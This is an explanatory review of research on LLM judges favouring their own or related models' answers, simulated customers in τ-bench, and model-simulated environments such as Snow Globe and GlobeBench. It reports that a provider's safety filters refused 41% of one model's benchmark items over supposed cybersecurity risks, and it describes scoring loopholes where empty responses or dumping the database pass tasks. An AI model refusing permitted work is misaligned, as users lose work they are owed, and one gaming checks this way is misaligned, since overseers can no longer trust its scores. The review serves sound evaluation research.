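Some tasks provide a standard that depends on neither people nor models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used IFEval, which tests instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They turned each instruction or software test into a criterion, and a program determined whether an answer met it. Twelve models wrote answers and judged one another's. The measure compares how often a judge passes answers that should fail:

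ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

If a judge passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

On LiveCodeBench, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1. It was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so wrong passes were rare and its high ratio need not mean a large change in scores. The ratios may be high because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how often the judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the group that was easiest to judge.

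The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but few were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so the test could not show whether GPT-5 favoured itself. Among the models tested with several methods on IFEval, pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than rubrics.

Pombal and colleagues also tested HealthBench, where no program can supply the right verdicts, so they used the majority verdict of five models. After adjustment for its general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more out of 100 than the majority did. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points more, while the two Llama models did not favour themselves.

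### How much is ordinary error?

Several studies argue that much apparent self-preference is either justified by the quality of the answers or unrelated to authorship. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason? (2025)* used tasks with known answers and found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, largely because those answers are more often correct. Harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions where the judge did poorly.

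But a judge that cannot solve a problem may also be fooled by other models' wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and comparing each with the same better answer:

excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

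On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of being better, on average, compared with 34.1% for other models' wrong answers. Only 20 percentage points of the apparent bias therefore depended on authorship, and that result comes from 20 problems. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6%, which was 5.1 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

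Roytburg and colleagues analysed 37,448 comparisons and concluded that ordinary judging error accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. Half of the results they re-examined lost statistical significance.

Readers cannot apply the 10.4% figure to every judge. The 89.6% appears to be a plain average of the reductions for 50 combinations of judge and dataset. When a judge favours its own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, the reduction exceeds 100%, which raises the average. Some judges kept a large bias. Gemma 2 9B kept 22.9 of its original 43.5 points on AlpacaEval, and Llama 3.3 70B kept 23.3 of 65.4 on MMLU. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias. The models in this study are now old.

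Pombal and colleagues' ratio compares a judge's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards others, so this objection applies less to it. They also looked at HealthBench criteria on which the panel had failed both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the judge, GPT-5 was 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer as Claude's.

Longer reasoning by the judge does not reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned for longer on IFEval.

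### Recognition and familiar wording

An early explanation was that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

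That correlation does not establish that recognition causes the preference, and no human ratings showed which summaries were better. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary test, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. When GPT-4's own summary was worse, GPT-4 still picked it about half the time, but it picked other models' worse summaries about 20 percentage points more often.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word. Most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity, so this preference could lead a judge to favour its own answers without recognising them. But Wataoka and colleagues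 had no perplexity figures for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference.

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations, recognition and perplexity, on nine open models. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Recognition may drive the bias, or judges may tend to identify code as their own when it looks good to them. Perplexity did not fully explain the bias, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the answers with the lowest perplexity.

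### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the judge's own writing from the test. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200, each sentence being a story element such as a description of a character or event. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7.

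Without labels, judges showed practically no self-preference (0.003 points) after adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness. This figure excludes two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. Including them raised it to 0.18 points, but another analysis of all ten judges, which allowed the effect to vary by judge, found no significant self-preference.

Chae and colleagues then paired each judge's own selections with another model's selections that the judge had scored about equally. They showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six of them scored selections higher with the "own" label than with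 no label, and lower with the "other" label than with no label.

The effect was smaller and less consistent for research proposals, which were scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

Chae and colleagues argue that the unlabelled result is evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had a recognisable pattern of choices. But they did not measure perplexity, and sentences from a fixed list may be equally familiar to a judge whichever model selects them. The test also deliberately removed wording as a factor, so the result does not rule out that judges respond to wording.

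Labels had the opposite effect in the medical study, where naming the model behind each answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Hiding the names would therefore have done little to prevent self-preference. Those labels were true and used names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", so a judge had to know its own name to recognise its answer from the label. The words "your own" may matter more in systems that ask a model to review and improve its own work.

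### Judges related to the models they test

A judge can also favour answers from other models in its family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to accept a failed answer as correct when it came from gpt-oss-120b, also an OpenAI model, as when it came from an unrelated model. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied this preference in older Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, using 9,312 judgements in which no judge saw its own output.

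Their results show how easily quality can distort the measurement. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased (+0.160) and Yi unbiased (−0.004). Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's the weakest. The better comparison is between judges looking at the same family's answers, with support counted as the share of comparisons won and ties counted as half:

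| Family of the answers | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The two judges were equally biased. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiar wording probably explains part of the family effect, which shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge. The true effect may be larger than measured, because the study counted a pair as a tie when the verdict changed with the order of the answers, which happened in 55.4% of pairs.

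Preference leakage is a bias that arises when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data for the model being judged. This can happen even if the judge and the judged model have different names and developers. For example, if a company trains a small model on thousands of answers written by GPT-5, and a benchmark then uses GPT-5 as its judge, the small model may have learned the style that the judge prefers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, showed that judges can favour models trained on data the judges generated.

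Preference leakage is hard to rule out because developers often do not disclose where their training data came from. Reserving one model family for judging may not prevent it, because different models' training texts overlap, as Dietz and colleagues point out. Similar behaviour may also affect judgements when the models have no known link. Awuni and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves.

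### Why agreement between similar judges is weak evidence

Agreement between two judges, which researchers often treat as a sign that both are right, is weaker evidence if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each give a wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 10% of answers. They would agree on the wrong verdict for 1% of answers if their mistakes were independent, but for 10% if they were always wrong about the same answers.

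| | Independent mistakes | Half of each judge's mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Total agreement | 82% | 90% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The judges that share mistakes agree more often, but the verdicts they agree on are more than four times as likely to be wrong. Readers cannot detect this from agreement figures alone, because those figures do not measure whether the verdicts are correct.

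Pombal and colleagues found that judges from five families wrongly passed some of the same answers. They looked at criteria that every tested model had failed, so the correct verdict was always "fail". They measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. Alpha would have been about 0 if the judges' mistakes had been independent, but it was 0.31 on IFEval (only 60 criteria) and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench (1,850 criteria).

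A majority vote reduced self-preference but did not remove it. On LiveCodeBench, replacing GPT-5's verdicts with the majority verdict of the five judges cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.15 to 4.18, still well above 1.

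## τ-bench: a model plays the customer

In the benchmarks so far, the judge saw only the tested model's finished answer. In τ-bench, which the software company Sierra released in June 2024, a second model, called the simulated user, plays a customer and talks to the tested model throughout the task. The tested model acts as a customer-service agent that can look up and change records through software tools. A program scores the agent by comparing the final state of a database with a fixed answer key. The simulated user does not score the agent, but its messages affect what the agent does to the database.

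### One task, step by step

The original benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the shop. The customer, Ivan Hernandez, wants to know when an order will arrive and, if it hasn't shipped, to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop cannot cancel a single item, Hernandez wants to cancel the whole order and get the refund on a gift card. If that is also impossible, Hernandez wants to keep the order.

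Only the simulated user sees these instructions. The agent sees the shop's policy and must ask for the rest. It must first identify the customer by email address or by name and postcode, and Hernandez does not remember the email address. Suppose the order has not shipped and Hernandez paid by credit card. The agent refuses the first request because the policy does not allow it to cancel only one item. It also refuses the gift card because refunds must go to the original payment method. Hernandez then decides to keep the order, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

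An overly agreeable simulated user might accept a refund to the credit card instead. The agent would then cancel the order, as the policy allows, and fail the task, because the answer key is correct only for a customer who follows the script.

Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as the total refund. A program searches the agent's messages for the expected text.

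Agents are often inconsistent from one attempt to the next. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts at the same task was only about 25%. The simulated user may cause some of this inconsistency, because its messages also vary.

### How much depends on the simulated customer

Barres and colleagues sampled conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and had two people check each one. The simulated customer made at least one mistake in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. Most of the mistakes were harmless, but in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones they made success impossible, for example because the simulated customer contradicted its assigned goal.

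At those rates, a perfect agent would score about 87%. GPT-4.1 scored 56% on the airline tasks and 74% on the retail tasks. If the error rates hold for all the tasks, the simulated user caused about 30% of GPT-4.1's airline failures and nearly half of its retail failures.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing only the model that plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four customer models.

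| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The same agent gained almost nine points when Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the customer. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at following a complicated script, or it may have seen the tasks in training, and the experiment cannot show which. GPT-4o did not do unusually well as the agent when it also played the customer, so these figures show no equivalent of the self-preference found in judges. But because the choice of customer can change the score, two agents' scores are comparable only if the same model played the customer for both.

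### People in the customer's place

Two studies from early 2026 put people in the simulated user's role. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in nearly every group they compared. Each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had chosen these tasks by running the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They grouped tasks into six difficulty levels by the number of successful runs, from zero to five, and took three from each level.

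The agent succeeded in 45.2% of attempts with US participants as customers, compared with 50.0% when GPT-4o simulated the customer. The difference was larger at some difficulty levels, and went in both directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

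An average can hide such differences, so Seshadri and colleagues also report a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with human users at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. Suppose there are two levels, with half the attempts at each.

| Level | Simulated users | People | Gap |
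|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Easy | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Average | 50% | 50% | |

The averages match, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points. The calibration error for the US participants was 15.1 points.

The agent also succeeded more often with White speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of attempts) than with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because the two groups differed in both race and dialect, the study cannot show that wording caused the difference. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between countries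 were not statistically significant.

The second study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covered all 165 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the agent. It compared 451 US participants with 31 models in the role of the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

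The transcripts suggest why. In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later could not identify the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and then confirmed the item, order number and refund method in a single message. The conversation took three turns with GPT-4o and eight with the human participant. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to push back, while simulated users tended to politely suggest an alternative.

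### What the likeness index measures

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each habit, such as using polite words, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of 48. The index averages six components, four for groups of habits, one for calibration and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The table compares the scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest-scoring simulator, with the scores people get when one batch of participants is compared with another.

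| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Sharing information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Calibration of success rates | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Communication style accounts for over 40% of the shortfall, and it includes habits such as using dashes, which probably matter little to the agent. On calibration, the component closest to the benchmark's own score, DeepSeek-V3.1 is less than four points behind people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human figure yet scored only 60.3 on the index, so a low index does not mean that a simulator produces misleading success rates.

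More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent did worse with these four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the task instructions.

Telling the model to act more like a person did not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. In the other study, an instruction to use fewer polite phrases reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular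 English but increased it for speakers of Standard American English.

### Does simulation make the tasks easier or harder?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the agent in an "easy mode". Seshadri and colleagues find that simulation overstates success on moderately difficult tasks but understates it on the hardest ones. Part of the understatement comes from how they defined difficulty.

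The difficulty levels come from the same five runs that supply the simulated success rates, so each level's simulated rate is fixed by definition at 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. A task the agent failed all five times is probably hard, but the agent may also have been unlucky. An agent with a 30% chance of success on a task will still fail five times in a row 17% of the time (0.7⁵). In new runs, even with the same simulated user, the agent would on average do better on the lowest-scoring tasks and worse on the highest-scoring ones, an effect called regression to the mean.

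We can roughly estimate how large the effect could be by assuming that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with k successes in five runs then has an expected success rate of (k + 1)/7 in new runs.

| Successes in five runs | Rate in those runs | Expected rate in new runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
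| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The last two columns differ by 8.6 points on average, so GPT-4o as the customer would have a calibration error of about 9 points when compared with itself. That is more than half of the 15.1 points measured with US participants. This estimate assumes an even spread. A spread that fits GPT-4o's original retail results (61% on one attempt, 25% on all eight of eight attempts) gives an error of 6 or 7 points.

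Regression to the mean does not explain everything, since it predicts about 14% on the hardest tasks, where people reached 30.8%, and 57% on the tasks where people reached only 39.0%. But each level contains just three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect. The levels are also unstable, since 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level when Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulation with the less polite customer.

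Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all 31 simulators, so a few unlucky runs have little effect. They also measured a calibration error of 8.1 points between batches of people, so even a perfect simulator would not be expected to have zero error.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, the agent did worse overall with people than with typical simulated users, although the gap in the smaller study was only about five points on 18 tasks. On the hardest tasks the agent did better with people, but there were only three such tasks, and regression to the mean could account for nearly half of the difference. The studies also used different agents and tasks, so it remains uncertain how much simulated users raise an agent's score.

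### Paid participants follow a script too

The people in these studies were playing the role of customers, mostly for pay, and had no order or refund of their own at stake. Seshadri and colleagues told participants to complete every request in their instructions and not to invent information, but otherwise to behave naturally.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to filter their participants, keeping only the conversations in which it judged that the person had followed the instructions and answered the survey responsibly. On 51 conversations that one of the researchers had labelled, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 good ones and accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones. A model therefore helped decide which people would serve as the standard for judging models. The filter may also have made the human group more obedient than ordinary customers.

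The answer key is valid only if the user follows the instructions they were given. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. A real customer does nothing wrong by changing their mind or forgetting a condition, but when a user does this in τ-bench, the final database no longer matches the key and the agent fails. A lower success rate with people therefore doesn't prove that the agent served them worse.

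### What the database check misses

Participants in the larger study also judged the agent themselves. They thought it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same whether τ-bench recorded a success or a failure.

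This does not show that the database check is wrong, because a customer may leave satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong item, or may be annoyed by a refusal that the policy required. The check measures whether the agent left the records in the prescribed state, not whether the customer was satisfied.

Simulated users are not a good substitute for the survey. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it scored the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length on how human it seemed and by 18% overall. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

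A more basic weakness of the check itself is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returns empty responses. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o with 35%. Doing nothing passes only 6% of the retail tasks.

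Zhu and colleagues found a second loophole in tasks where the program searches the agent's messages for text from the database. An agent that prints the whole database would pass these tasks, which make up 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. Neither loophole involves the simulated user, so replacing it with people would not close them.

Some of the answer keys were also unreliable. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors in conversation, found noisy annotations in τ-bench and kept only 27 of the 50 airline tasks and 71 of the 115 retail tasks. The study also dropped tasks that leave the database unchanged or require a transfer to a human, so not all the excluded tasks were faulty.

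### What later versions changed

Sierra's τ²-bench, from June 2025, added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. In one task, a phone has no service because it is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent cannot see the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the settings and reseat the card. The simulated customer calls a tool for each step and ordinary code returns the result, so the customer doesn't have to invent what is on the screen. In some other benchmarks, a model also produces the environment's responses.

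The task counts as solved when the phone has service again. A program generates the tasks by combining known faults and checks that the problem persists until every repair step is complete, so an agent cannot pass by doing nothing.

With these constraints, the simulated user made mistakes in 16% of 50 conversations, compared with 40% in retail. Mistakes that made success impossible fell from six conversations (12%) to three (6%), a drop that could be chance. The check covered only whether the simulated user followed its instructions and continued the conversation naturally, and did not compare it with people doing the same tasks.

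GPT-4.1's success rate on the telecom tasks was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it controlled all the tools itself. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the drop was 25 points. Barres and colleagues attribute the drops to the difficulty of communicating and coordinating with the user, though the simulated user's own mistakes probably account for a small part of them.

In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* corrected tasks in all three domains, many of them after an audit by Amazon and contributions from outside developers, including Anthropic. It removed wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions, so scores from before and after the corrections are not directly comparable. The release also added a banking domain, where the agent has to search 698 documents for the right policy. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the banking tasks at launch, and 40% when it was given exactly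 the documents it needed.

Another addition tests agents that speak. The simulated caller may have an accent, interrupt the agent or call from a noisy café. At launch, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks under these conditions, while text agents that reason before answering completed about 85%. *τ-Voice*, the paper on this test, attributes 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent. The remaining 10% to 21% had other causes, such as the simulated caller.

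### What simulated users are still good for

Barres and colleagues report that running GPT-4.1 as the customer costs only about six cents per task, so a developer can repeat the same test after every change to an agent. Newer benchmarks also use simulated customers. *T1-Bench* (2026), for example, runs whole conversations between a simulated customer and an agent with no people involved.

Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several models playing the customer and, where possible, checking them against a diverse group of people. Zhou and colleagues still consider simulation valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. In their view, a good score shows that an agent can handle the simulator used in the test, and agreement across several simulators makes the result more convincing. Any claim about real users needs a separate test with people.

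Neither study shows whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as people do, which matters most when choosing between agents. Each study tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of theirs with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated users. For future benchmarks, they suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

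## Snow Globe and GlobeBench: a model decides what happens next

In τ-bench, a model plays the customer, but an ordinary program works out what changes when the agent cancels an order. In a simulated environment, a model works out those changes too.

### Programs, umpires and models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, define such an environment as a function W:

(sₙ, rₙ) = W(s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

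Here s₀ is the starting situation, the a's are the agent's actions and the later s's are the environment's responses. The value of rₙ is 1 if the latest action completes the task and 0 if not. In an online shop, aₙ might be a search for blue shirts and sₙ the page of results.

A program, a person or a model can serve as W. A program applies fixed rules consistently, but it can handle only the actions its writers provided for. A human umpire can handle almost any action, but slowly, and two umpires may decide differently. A model can also handle almost any action, within seconds, but it usually has to work out the current situation from the text of the history, and it may invent facts.

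In the nineteenth century, umpires' judgment began to replace rules in military wargames. The Prussian game Kriegsspiel met resistance because its rules were so burdensome, according to Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield (2025) in War Room, a journal of the US Army War College. In a later version, Free Kriegsspiel, the game's directors decided outcomes using their own expertise instead of charts and tables. Some officers then complained that "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly".

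The War College has tried using language models to help with this. In its three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a model compared the two teams' plans and recommended an outcome, using criteria it had chosen. For large battles, the faculty decided the outcome and the model filled in the losses. The faculty had to correct some details the model had invented, and they kept human review as the final step. They considered the game a successful teaching exercise, which doesn't require accurate outcomes.

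### How Snow Globe runs a wargame

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, software that lets models fill every role in a wargame, including the umpire's. Players can propose anything that would be possible in real life, whereas earlier automated wargames mostly gave them a fixed list of moves. Snow Globe is a tool for running games, not a benchmark, but a benchmark could use the same design.

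Each player model receives the history of the game and a description of its character, and states its plan without seeing the other players' plans. The umpire model then combines the plans into an account of what happens over a period such as the next month. This account becomes part of the history for the next turn. Hogan and Brennen add "Include unexpected consequences" to the umpire's prompt so that it produces events nobody planned, such as civil unrest.

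The umpire's most common faults are repeating itself from turn to turn and inventing plans that the players never stated. Hogan and Brennen still see invention as essential to open-ended games, which is reasonable if the aim is to explore what might happen. In a benchmark, however, an event the umpire invents, such as a riot, could decide whether the tested model passes.

A test of the system's realism simulated a dispute between two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. Each leader was either a "dove", told to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk", told to pursue national goals even if that meant starting a war.

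| Azuristan's leader | Crimsonia's leader | Games with armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The rise from 4 to 14 is unlikely to be chance, although the rise from 1 to 4 could easily be. The result shows that the players' instructions affect the outcome, but not that the umpire understands how crises escalate, because the instructions mention war and the test included no comparison with expert umpires or real crises. Hogan and Brennen also caution against trusting the raw probabilities.

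### GlobeBench: predictions compared with real software

Unlike an umpire's rulings about a war, a model's predictions about software can be checked by running the software. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of check to test how well models simulate databases, business systems, text games and other software. In each of its 1,632 items, a model receives the history of an interaction and one final action, and has to give the software's response. The researchers executed the action to get the correct response.

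The benchmark has two main kinds of items. A probe checks one consequence of an earlier event, such as whether a user can still open a file after losing permission. A long audit requires a lengthy output that depends on events throughout the history, which may contain over a thousand turns. The 945 long audits make up more than half of the items.

In one game, earlier turns had used up a limit on crafting. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt to craft an item would succeed, but the attempt failed in the real game. The prediction was plausible based on the final action alone, without the limit set eleven turns earlier.

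For 955 items, the correct response comes from programs that follow rules the researchers wrote for the benchmark, rather than from software in ordinary use. These responses are right under those rules, but predicting them may not take the same skill as predicting what a company's own systems would do.

The table shows seven of the 20 models tested. The last two are specialised simulators. Patronus AI, the company behind GlobeBench, also made the Digital World Model.

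| Model | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 14.5% |
| Digital World Model | 5.2% |

Safety filters from Claude Opus 5.5's provider blocked 41% of the items, nearly always over supposed cybersecurity risks. GlobeBench counts these refusals as failures, so the model would probably have scored higher without the filters.

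Specialised training has worked much better elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on records of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and it then predicted 99.9% of the game's responses exactly. The best general model, given three examples, reached 77%. But the small model was tested on the same game it had trained on, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would simulate unfamiliar software.

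### Typical errors

About 53% of the wrong answers in GlobeBench contained at least one incorrect value. Another 23% had no incorrect value but left out or added fields. The rest had no fields to compare, for example because the answer was in prose.

Many of these answers look competent. In one audit, models had to decide which requests a voting system would allow. The voting weights depended on a number that had changed 49 times over 720 turns and never appeared in the history. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct number, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262 and then applied every later rule correctly, so its answer was internally consistent but wrong.

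Saban and colleagues report that success falls from 43.5%, when an action changes nothing, to 5.1%, when it also changes objects it doesn't name. The second figure is hard to interpret because the researchers assigned 953 of its 977 items to that category when designing them, instead of measuring what changed. On the 24 items they did measure, models succeeded 52% of the time. The 5.1% therefore mostly reflects the long audits, which are also hard because one wrong value fails the whole item.

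The same problem affects the comparison by distance. Success falls from 42% to 11% when the deciding event is more than 40 turns back, but the gap disappears among items built from the same template. The longest audits have no short counterparts, so the data cannot show whether distance makes them hard.

### Checking GlobeBench's own answers

Six people with computer science degrees rated the correct responses for 200 items. On the 80 items that all six rated, everyone gave full marks for consistency with the history. But few of these items were long audits, the largest and hardest group, so the human check covers that group poorly.

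OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as judge, rated nearly the whole benchmark and gave 392 items a low score on at least one criterion. Some of these were false alarms. On the items that all six people had rated, the judge gave nine low consistency scores where every person had given full marks. In five of the nine, it had recalculated a value and disagreed with the software. Saban and colleagues replayed the database commands for two of those five, and the software's answer was right both times. The judge had lost track of the state, the kind of error GlobeBench is meant to measure.

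The judge also gave every item full marks for having the correct outcome, but this is not evidence of quality because the judge was comparing the software's response with itself.

For 1,001 items, at least one tested model produced the right answer without seeing it, which is better evidence that those items are fair. No model solved the other 631, most of which are long audits, and some of the 631 may be unreasonable as well as difficult.

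Terra also grades predictions when fixed rules cannot determine whether they match the correct response. Its grades agreed with the researchers' provisional verdicts in 79% of 130 borderline cases.

### Right reply, wrong state

A simulator can give the agent a correct reply and still get the underlying state wrong. For example, it might confirm a hotel booking but fail to record it, and nothing would look wrong until the agent checked the booking later.

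*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured replies and states separately. It gave seven models the full current state and the code of the tool the agent was using. The models got the new state right at least 99% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. When three or more changes were involved and the new state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply at least half the time.

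These figures probably understate what models can do. The models answered without extended reasoning, and some changes, such as the time on a computer's clock, were impossible to predict without running the code. If a model got one such value wrong, the whole state counted as wrong.

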